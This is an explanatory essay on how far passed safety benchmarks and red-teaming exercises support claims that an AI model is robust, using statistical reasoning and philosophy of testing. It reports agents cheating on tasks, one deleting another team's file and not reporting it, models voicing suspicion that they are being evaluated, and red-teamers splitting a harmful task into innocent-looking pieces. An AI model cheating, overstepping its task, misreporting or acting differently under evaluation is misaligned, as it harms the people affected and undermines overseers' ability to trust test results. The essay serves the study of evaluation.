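# How much a record of passed safety tests supports the claim that an AI model is robust

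## What passing a safety test means

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety before release and publish the results. Testers check, for instance, whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, write code to break into a computer, or respond badly to a user who talks about suicide. When a model does well, its developer cites the results as a reason to think it is safe enough to release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that every major AI laboratory now does this, and that regulators have begun to treat the results as their main evidence.

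A model's passing record consists of all the safety tests it has passed, together with how people chose and ran them. Developers often cite this record as evidence that a model is robust, meaning that it keeps behaving safely when the inputs change, especially when someone is trying to make it misbehave. How well the record supports that claim depends a good deal on what the tests were.

### Benchmarks and red-teaming

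A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that every model receives in the same form. The reason for this, according to *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), is that if the conditions stay constant, any difference between two models' results must come from the models. The tester sends each item, scores each response and reports an aggregate, usually a percentage. A safety benchmark might contain a few hundred harmful requests, and the percentage is the share that the model declined or handled safely.

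In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail. They read the model's responses and adjust their requests by rewording them, placing them in a story, or splitting them into parts that look innocent. A technique that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Testers report either the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produced a failure, or only whether they got past the safeguards.

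The two methods overlap, because a developer can keep a jailbreak found by a red team as a benchmark item and try it on every later model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes this practice, called regression testing, alongside new rounds of automated red-teaming.

A model passes a benchmark item when its response satisfies the scoring rule, but it passes a red-teaming exercise when the testers run out of time or money before they find the failure they were looking for. The value of a red-teaming pass therefore depends heavily on how good the testers were.

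### How a response gets its score

Unlike multiple-choice tests, most tests of harmful behaviour have no right answer, so a person or another AI model uses a written rubric to decide which responses count as failures. For GPT-5, OpenAI used language models as graders and a measure called "not_unsafe". A response passes if the grader finds nothing in it that is unsafe under the relevant OpenAI policy.

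Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model, how testers try to draw out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and how they sample, and that changing any of the last four changes the rate without changing the model. A failure rate is therefore the probability that the model fails on one input drawn from a stated source under a stated scoring rule, and it is hard to interpret without knowing both. For example, a grader that misses half of all harmful responses halves the apparent failure rate, and someone who reads only the headline figure can't tell.

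Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, 1,640 responses in all, and found a response worse than a fixed refusal for four prompts, about 1.2%. That figure is a share of prompts, but users receive responses, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 were worse than the refusal.

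### One developer's report

Developers usually publish their results in a document that they call a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is a fair specimen and runs to more than 200 pages. (The company has since upgraded the model: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the new version on 9 November.)

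Anthropic's basic test of harmful requests used single messages covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic reported a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts to which the model responded without facilitating the requested harm. The rate was 94.67% when testers reached the model through its programming interface with no further instructions. It was 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) includes safety guidance. The failure rate was about eleven times lower on claude.ai, at 0.47% compared with 5.33%, even though the underlying model was the same.

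Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly to see a wider variety of possible failures. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Many such responses actively discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because they included procedural detail. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noticed that the newer version's scores had slipped somewhat and suspected that the model is often right and the rubric wrong. That may be so, but a reader who doubts the grader's failing grades has some reason to doubt its passing grades too.

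A model that refused everything would score 100% on such a test. To guard against this, Anthropic also sends benign requests on sensitive subjects and measures how often the model refuses them. It refused 0% through the interface and 0.34% on claude.ai.

In a red-teaming exercise, a contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits, meaning working attack code, for publicly documented software flaws. Its testers obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many tasks. They reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one consisted of permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those sessions they ended up with an exploit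 after a weaker AI model supplied the missing steps. Whether those ten sessions count as passes is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic, the model's developer, made that judgement.

Two other firms also tested the model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try 200 harmful or borderline queries and got useful information for two of them.

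In the executive summary, Anthropic condenses all this to one sentence, stating that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its example of such a jailbreak is a technique that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a powerful model. Later in the document, Anthropic adds that it does not expect its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous exchanges, to be perfectly robust.

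On 3 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. Six days later, it revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That section covers whether the model itself pursues unwanted ends, and the revision added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

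### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two senses, and developers' summaries do not always separate them. Average-case robustness means a low failure rate on the inputs the developer expects in use. Worst-case robustness means that a capable person trying to make the model fail could not do so within stated limits of time, money and access. Burden and colleagues make a similar distinction between evaluations that report an aggregate over many inputs and those that look for the extremes.

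A model can pass safety tests without being robust. If it gives a harmful answer to only one phrasing in a million, it will get full marks on almost any benchmark, and almost no ordinary user will see it fail. But if someone finds that phrasing and posts it online, everyone who copies it will get the harmful answer.

Fable 5.1's score of 99.53% measures average-case behavior. It is decent evidence that the model, as deployed on claude.ai, seldom helps with a plainly harmful request sent in a single message. It is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could get, because the testers could not respond to a refusal by trying another approach. The Trajectory Labs exercise is evidence about the worst case, and its red-teamers found a tactic, splitting the task, that no single-message test could have revealed. But the exercise only supports a claim about resistance to about 74 hours of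 skilled effort, and outside attackers may have much longer. The two exercises also tested slightly different things, since Anthropic ran the single-message test without the extra safeguards it applies in production, while the red-teamers attacked the model with its safeguards on.

A percentage can mislead even when the test inputs are attacks. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on average, but an attacker may be able to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, an attacker who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. A model can therefore refuse most attacks and still be likely to fail against a persistent attacker. The 83% figure is not an estimate of Astra's real exposure, because OpenAI has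 other safeguards behind the refusals and real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn, and a model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again.

### How much a result should change a belief

Probability theory offers a simple way to express the weight of a test result. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the result, and the posterior is the probability after taking the result into account. What connects them is the likelihood ratio: how probable the result is if the model is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the model is safe. With both beliefs written as odds, the rule is

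posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 1. The model then passes a test that an unsafe model would pass half as often as a safe one. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio of 0.5 gives posterior odds of 1 to 2, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls from one half to one third. An evaluator who started at 90% would still be at about 82% after the same result.

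If safe and unsafe models would pass a test equally often, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1, and a pass should not change anyone's estimate of whether a model is safe. This is the case for a test that every model passes, and repeating such a test adds no evidence.

The ratio also depends on what "unsafe" means. If it means failing on one request in a hundred, an average-case standard, then an unsafe model would rarely get through many hundreds of varied requests without a failure, and the ratio is small. A worst-case standard counts a model as unsafe if any technique, however obscure, would draw out the harmful answer. Kaur argues that under this standard a benchmark without failures leaves the ratio close to 1 whatever its length, because a model with a rare hidden weakness would pass almost as often as a model with none.

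### 520 requests without a failure

A clean sheet is a set of tests in which nobody observed a failure. Suppose a model receives 520 harmful requests, gives one response to each, and produces no failure under the scoring rule. Kaur uses 520 because it is the size of AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public benchmarks of harmful requests. If the 520 tests are independent draws from one source, the clean sheet puts the failure rate on that source below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Concluding anything more requires information beyond the number of tests.

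What a pass means depends partly on how the testers chose the requests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a set it had already used for earlier models. It had introduced that set because scores on its older one were nearly maxed out, and had built it around conversations that its models at the time did not handle well. OpenAI warned that error rates on the set do not represent those in average traffic. Making no errors on it would be a real achievement, unlike making none on requests that every recent model refuses.

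The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the requests differ from one another. Benchmark writers often generate items from a few templates, and 520 rewordings of twenty requests may provide little more evidence than the twenty alone.

The test set's history is just as important. Burden and colleagues describe two ways a benchmark becomes unreliable with use: published items get into training data, and developers who test repeatedly on one set end up fitting their models to it. Deliberate reuse is still useful for checking repairs. When a model passes a regression test on an old jailbreak, the developer learns that the repair has held, but not how the model would handle an attack that nobody has tried yet.

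What a pass means also depends on whether the test's requests look like real use. In an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for benchmarks that close the gap between evaluated and real-world reliability. Closing it is hard partly because models increasingly recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its two newest models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has seen more signs of the same awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

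People who study testing would interpret the 520 passes differently. Some count passes as evidence, with each independent pass lowering the highest failure rate a reader can reasonably believe. Others hold that a pass counts only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the flaw if it existed, which they call the test's severity. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a run of successes, however long, makes a general claim more probable. Some software-reliability researchers maintain that no practical amount of testing can, on its own, demonstrate the very low failure rates required for the most dangerous uses.

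## The view that passes can be counted

Statisticians have a standard way to interpret a run of tests without a failure. If a model fails on some fixed share of the requests from a source, each request it handles safely makes a high share less plausible, and statisticians can calculate how much less without a theory of how the model works. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent draws from one source and that the grader recognises failures.

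Medical researchers reason this way about side effects. If 1,500 patients take a new painkiller and none has a bad reaction, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 such patients would have one. People who count passes think the same reasoning applies to language models, which are much cheaper to test than painkillers.

### The highest failure rate that fits a clean sheet

If a model fails each request with probability p, it passes n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass 520 requests in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so 520 passes without a failure more or less rule out that rate. They don't rule out a rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

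The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sheet would have exactly a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 tests this gives 0.57%, or one request in 174, as in the earlier AdvBench example. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is accurate for 520 tests, where it gives 0.58%, but rougher for 20, where it gives 15% instead of the exact 13.9%.

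The bound hardly depends on how many requests the model will eventually receive, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the sample's size. A random sample of 520 tests can therefore bound the failure rate even for a model that handles millions of conversations a day. The bound applies only to the population the tests were sampled from.

The 95% describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such test runs would have no failures. This isn't quite the same as a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 0.57%, which would require a prior.

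*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, shows how to report such a result. In one of its checks, an automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components where it should have found nothing. This put an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, so the check passed. The limit applies only to components of the kind sampled, and it does not show that the evaluator never raises a false alarm.

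AI developers don't always publish enough detail for a reader to do the same. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A reader can't use any of these counts directly as n in the formula. The paper selected documents by a fixed rule, so it can't show how common such reporting is.

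A "0%" reported without a failure count may also be a rounded figure. Two failures in 520 is 0.38%, which rounds to 0%, and with two failures the upper bound is about 1.2%, twice the bound for no failures.

### The chance that the next request passes

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that, before any observations, every possible rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

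(n + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the rule of succession. For a model with 520 passes it gives 521/522, or about 99.8%.

The same prior gives an answer for longer runs. After n passes, the probability density that Laplace's reasoner assigns to a failure rate p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. A model with that rate passes the next m requests with probability (1 − p)^m, and averaging this over all the possible rates gives

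(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

A model that has passed all 520 of its tests has a 521/1041 chance, or almost exactly 50%, of passing the next 520 as well. After an unbroken run of passes of any length, another run of the same length is about as likely as not. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of no failures can forecast only the next 27 requests. The chance of no failures in the next 10,000 is about 5%.

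Someone who adopts this prior can also say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about 0.57%, which a confidence bound alone doesn't allow. The two approaches give nearly the same figure here. But the prior is odd, since it implies an even chance, before testing, that the model fails more than half the time, which few people would believe of a current chatbot.

An evaluator might instead start out expecting a failure rate of about 1%, as confidently as if they had already seen 98 clean tests. The chance that the next 520 requests all pass then rises only from 50% to 54%, so the oddness matters little in this case. The chance would rise a great deal if the evaluator began by taking seriously the possibility that the rate is exactly zero.

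Laplace's rule gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood the principle governing the days and seasons. The equivalent for an AI model would be knowing why it refuses harmful requests, and counting refusals doesn't provide that knowledge.

### Comparing two failure rates

An upper bound identifies rates that the passes make hard to believe. Kaur asks how far the passes should move someone who is choosing between two particular rates. One is a rate p that counts as unsafe, and the other is half of it, p/2, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is then

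[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

An evaluator starts at even odds and then sees a model pass 520 tests without a failure. If the unsafe rate is 1%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability that the model is the unsafe one falls from 50% to about 7%. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. At 0.01%, it falls only to 49%. The test becomes less able to separate the two models as the failure becomes rarer, because both are then likely to finish without showing it.

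Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean tests a given conclusion requires. All the figures assume independent tests.

| What the clean sheet achieves | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the rate is p and not p/2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Puts the 95% upper bound at or below p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
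| Divides those odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides those odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, with 520 requests, is long enough to support three of the four conclusions when the rate at issue is 1 in 100, but too short to support any of them at the rates in the other columns. Kaur thinks critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless have overcorrected, because benchmarks of ordinary length can provide substantial evidence about failures that happen 1 time in 100. Kaur accepts that no feasible benchmark would be long enough for the rarest harms.

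I think the case for counting is strongest here, because a developer can use the table to see what a test could establish before anyone runs it.

 

The result depends heavily on the choice of p/2 as the safe rate, however. With an unsafe rate of 1% and the same 520 passes, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of about 14 if the safe rate is 0.5%, about 111 if it is 0.1%, and only 1.7 if it is 0.9%. Rates that lie close together are hard to tell apart, so a statement that a test "shifted the odds fourteenfold" means little unless the reader knows which two rates the evaluator compared.

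Both rates can also be wrong. A model that failed on 0.5% of requests would pass all 520 only about 7% of the time, so passing all 520 suggests a failure rate lower than either 0.5% or 1%. The likelihood ratio doesn't show this because it only compares those two rates.

Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Supporting that claim takes much more testing than showing that the new model's failure rate is low. Suppose the old model fails on 1% of requests and the new one on 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,679 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 requests each, the chance is 22.6%.

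### How much evidence a release needs

How small the likelihood ratio should be depends on what is at stake. Kaur defines a loss ratio, L, as the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1 to L. To bring the prior odds down that far, the clean sheet must have a likelihood ratio no greater than

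1 / (L × prior odds).

A regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts at even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. The last row of the table shows that this takes 915 clean tests if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

A more trusting regulator, who starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe, would need 478 clean tests at the 1-in-100 rate. A suspicious one who starts at 90% would need 1,351. Their requirements differ by less than a factor of three because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds and of L. The failure rate has a much bigger effect, since a failure that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many tests. This is a point in favour of counting, because people who disagree about how far to trust a developer may still roughly agree on how much testing to demand.

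The rule's weak point is the sharp line it draws between the two hypotheses. It treats a model that fails on 1% of requests as a disaster, as bad as a hundred delays, and one that fails on 0.5% as acceptable. Few real harms change so abruptly. If each failure does about the same damage, total harm rises steadily with the failure rate, and a regulator would do better to average the harm over all the rates that the test leaves plausible.

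### Whether a clean sheet can outweigh a failure

Kaur also claims, more surprisingly, that with 520 tests and an unsafe rate of 1%, passing every test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. This sounds as if a developer could use 520 passes to outweigh one failure.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support that reading. A model that fails on 1% of requests should fail about five times in 520, and one that fails on 0.5% should fail between two and three times. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it also favours the safer hypothesis, by 6.8 to 1, compared with 13.7 to 1 for no failures. Kaur has therefore compared two reassuring results and found the one without a failure more reassuring. Kaur later points out that a single failure can be evidence of safety in this way.

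The effect of each result on the odds that the rate is p and not p/2, again for 520 tests, is as follows.

| Unsafe rate p | Failures expected at p | No failures | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | odds ÷ 13.7 | odds ÷ 6.8 |
| 0.2% | 1.04 | odds ÷ 1.68 | odds × 1.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | odds ÷ 1.30 | odds × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | odds ÷ 1.03 | odds × 1.95 |

One failure is evidence of danger only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.267%. A clean sheet is stronger evidence than one failure only if that rate is above about 0.133%, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. Both conditions hold only between these two rates, or roughly between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. In that range, both results are weak evidence, since the failure multiplies the odds of danger by at most 1.41 and the clean sheet divides them by at most 2. A longer test moves the range down in proportion, so with 5,200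 tests it would run from about 0.013% to 0.027%.

These comparisons concern rates, so they apply to average-case robustness. Worst-case robustness depends on whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, and one reproduced failure is very strong evidence that it can. If the procedure had a 5% chance of reporting such a failure from a model that could not produce one, the finding would multiply the odds that the model can produce the output by 20. Kaur treats this as a separate question and warns against comparing its numbers with those in the table.

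### Cheating rates on a public tracker

Some recent measurements indicate how often current models fail. Gray Swan, one of the firms that had tested Fable 5.1, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. It gives AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, ordinary work in 25 scenarios. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was assigned to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

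OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. If that is its true rate and the runs are independent, an evaluator would need about 373 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. With only 25 runs, the evaluator would see no cheating about 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, the evaluator would need 271 runs for GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%), 72 for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), 36 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and four for Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). A short test is therefore likely to detect a model that cheats often but miss one that cheats rarely, so evaluators need longer tests as cheating rates fall.

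The measured rates are uncertain too. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was also 4.1%. An evaluator would need 37 clean runs if the true rate were 7.8%, and 249 if it were 1.2%. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and those runs will often end the same way, so they probably carry less information than five unrelated runs.

An average over scenarios can also hide differences between them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that Astra cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating in far more than 0.8% of runs. The rate also varies with the kind of failure. In Gray Swan's tests of jailbreaks that seek help with weapons, a single attempt against Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for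 chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate may be too high for an agent that works all day. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan advises aiming for a rate very close to 0%, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities a day and cheated on 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on about 55% of days. To be 95% confident that it would cheat on no more than one day in twenty, an evaluator would need about 5,840 runs without cheating.

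## The view that only tests likely to find a flaw count

Counting passes works badly when the tests had little chance of exposing the flaw. Proponents of another view therefore judge a pass by how likely the test was to find a flaw. By that standard, withstanding a skilled attacker for a few days can be stronger evidence of robustness than handling thousands of routine requests safely, and some passes are no evidence at all.

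### Surviving attempts at refutation

The idea comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science. He started from the logical point that no number of observations can prove a universal claim, because the next one might contradict it, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. A claim of worst-case robustness is universal, so a thousand refusals can't prove it, but one working jailbreak refutes it.

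As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper also believed that people can find evidence for almost any theory, so a successful prediction should count only if it was risky. Einstein's theory predicted that massive bodies bend light. Physicists who knew only Newton's theory would have thought this very unlikely, and the astronomers who checked it in 1919 could have refuted Einstein. Popper thought psychoanalysts ran no such risk because they could explain any behaviour.

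Popper said that a theory gains corroboration when it survives serious attempts to refute it. Corroboration is a report on how the theory has stood up to tests so far. It isn't a probability that the theory is true, and Popper denied that it entitles anyone to rely on the theory in future.

Attempts to find a flaw have to be serious. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, quotes Popper telling testers to look for faults where "these might be expected in the light of all our knowledge". For a language model, that would mean starting with the attacks that worked on its predecessors. Popper also wanted testers to agree beforehand on which results would refute the theory. A developer that does this will find it harder to explain away a successful attack afterwards.

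Developers cite safety records to justify releasing a model, however, and Popper's account doesn't support that use. A company that releases a model is predicting how it will behave with real users, and corroboration covers only how it has behaved in tests. Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, retells a similar objection by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Climate forecasts are meant to guide governments, but governments have little reason to act on them if scientists can say only that nobody has refuted the theory yet.

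### Diminishing returns

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper observed that repeating a test brings diminishing returns. He explained that a test's severity depends on background knowledge, which is whatever people take for granted when they run it. A test is severe if people would not expect the theory's prediction to come true on that knowledge alone. Once a theory has passed a test, the result becomes part of the background knowledge. People then expect another pass, so the same test is less severe the next time, although a new kind of test may still be severe. On this account, a red team that tries last year's jailbreaks on a model for the tenth time should learn little if the model refuses again.

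Alan Musgrave, a former research assistant of Popper's, objected in *Popper and "Diminishing Returns from Repeated Tests"* (1975) that Popper could not explain this without induction, which is reasoning from past cases to new ones. After a model refuses nine times, we add only a report of those refusals to our background knowledge. Nothing about the tenth attempt follows from that report by logic alone. Expecting a tenth refusal therefore requires induction, which Popper held that science never uses.

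Popper could instead have added a generalisation to the background knowledge, such as "the model always refuses this jailbreak". But adopting the generalisation is also an inductive step, and it would make the test lose its value all at once, when that value was supposed to diminish gradually.

Norton finds the same problem in the idea of a risky prediction. Calling a prediction risky means making a claim about what people should have expected without the theory, and Popper had no explanation of why that expectation would be rational.

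People who count passes don't have this problem, because they accept induction. Under Laplace's rule of succession, each successive pass is less surprising and changes the estimate less. Musgrave's criticism is therefore a stronger objection to Popper's philosophy than to his advice. Testers can still move on to new kinds of attack, provided they admit they are assuming the old results will continue to hold.

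### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, accuses Popper's followers of a bait and switch, because they win agreement that a theory should survive severe tests but then can't show that their own tests are severe. Popper asked testers to try sincerely to refute a theory, but a sincere tester may be incompetent. His followers also prefer whichever theory has best survived criticism, but even the best-tested theory in a group may have had very little testing. A developer makes the same kind of comparison when it calls a model its most thoroughly tested yet.

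Mayo's own requirement concerns what the test was capable of finding. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, define it for a hypothesis H and data x. H passes a severe test with x if two conditions hold:

- **S1:** x agrees with H.
- **S2:** if H were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed less well with H than x does.

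Severity is the probability in S2. Their example is a student who scores very high on a hard exam. If someone who hadn't mastered the material would almost never score so high, the score is good evidence that this student has mastered it. (The philosopher Peter Lipton's tracking requirement, for track records in general, is similar in spirit.)

Severity describes how thoroughly a test probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and it depends on the exact claim. Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), gives the example of water that should average no more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A hundred measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true average is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, but the severity is 0.84 for "above 151" and only 0.16 for "above 153".

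When data agree with a claim (S1 holds) but the test had little or no chance of exposing the claim's faults (S2 fails), Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test". Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) quote the phrase from her 2018 book in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. A perfect score on a safety benchmark is such a case if every recent model, safe or not, refuses all the benchmark's requests, or if the grader can't recognise a harmful response.

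For a random sample of requests, severity leads to the same conclusions as counting. Suppose a model passes 520 independent tests. The claim that its failure rate is below 1% then has a severity of 99.5%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have had a 99.5% chance of failing at least once. The severity falls to 41% for the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and to 5% for below 0.01%. It is 95% for the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, which is the upper bound that counting gives.

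### A search too weak to find much

The two approaches differ on worst-case robustness, where nobody has a random sample of all possible attacks. The strength of the evidence then depends on how well the testers searched for attacks.

In a hypothetical case based loosely on the Trajectory Labs exercise, red-teamers spend 74 hours on a model and, unlike the real testers, find nothing. We assume that if a jailbreak exists, they have the same chance of finding it in each hour of work, and that they never report one that doesn't exist. An evaluator who initially saw a 50% chance that a jailbreak of a given difficulty existed would revise that estimate as follows.

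| Average time needed to find the jailbreak | Chance that 74 hours would have found it | Probability that it exists, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 97.5% | 2.4% |
| 100 hours | 52% | 32% |
| 1,000 hours | 7% | 48% |

The search is a severe test for jailbreaks that take about 20 hours to find. It provides almost no evidence about jailbreaks that take 1,000 hours, which is how long 25 attackers would spend in total in one working week. The evidence is probably even weaker than these figures suggest, because red-teamers tend to try their best ideas first and their later hours are likely to be less productive.

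### Campaigns that break almost everything

A search can also be strong and still provide little evidence when it fails. Kaur shows this with two rates. One, q₁, is the probability that a red-teaming campaign finds a failure if the model is unsafe. The other, q₀, is the same probability if the model is safe. "Safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, so a safe model may still fail occasionally. When a campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

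(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

A campaign that finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would find nothing in 10% of the unsafe models and 90% of the safe ones. A clean result is therefore one-ninth as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need roughly 4,400 requests without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

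Now suppose the campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. It finds none in the other 10% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. If five independent campaigns with these rates all find no failures, the ratio falls only to 0.13, which is weaker evidence than a single campaign that finds none with rates of 90% and 10%. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.

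The table shows what an evaluator should believe after one campaign finds nothing.

| Finds a failure in | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 10% unsafe | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of unsafe, 10% of safe models | 1/9 | 1.2% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% of unsafe, 85% of safe models | 2/3 | 6.9% | 40% | 86% |
| 90% of unsafe, 90% of safe models | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

All three campaigns have the same success rate against unsafe models. If a red team reports only this rate, readers can't judge how strongly a failed campaign supports the claim that a model is safe. If the team can break nearly every model, safe or not, then a campaign that finds no flaw may only mean that the team performed worse than usual.

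The calculation treats a whole campaign as one trial. Kaur warns that a red-teamer who sends a hundred requests, each shaped by the last response, has run only one trial. To run another, someone else has to start again without knowing what the first person learned. The more than 6,500 requests in the Trajectory Labs exercise therefore amount to far fewer independent tests, and putting that number into the counting formulas would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

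### Measuring how good the testers are

To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. They could train a hidden weakness into a copy of the model and give it to the red-teamers without telling them. If the red-teamers miss it, their failure to find anything in the real model is much weaker evidence that it is robust. Without a control, an outsider can't tell whether testers found nothing because the model is robust or because they searched poorly. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with planted flaws but almost never publish how often their testers find them.

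A few controls give only a rough estimate of q₁. If red-teamers catch nine out of ten, the best estimate is 90%, but a true rate as low as 61% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence. With q₀ at 10%, a rate of 61% would raise the likelihood ratio for an empty campaign from 1/9 to about 0.44. More controls would narrow the range, but at 74 hours each, even ten would take 740 hours of skilled work before anyone tested the real model.

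The control model also has to resemble the model being tested. A planted weakness may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. And if the tested model behaves better when it suspects a test, but the control does not, the red-teamers will seem better at finding flaws than they are. Kaur considers this the most serious problem that test-aware models pose for this framework.

Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model known to be safe, and an evaluator can't make one the way they can make an unsafe model by adding a flaw. Testing a model to confirm that it is safe enough to be the control would require the same evidence the evaluator is trying to obtain. An older model with a good history in use might work as the control, but attackers may not have found its flaws yet.

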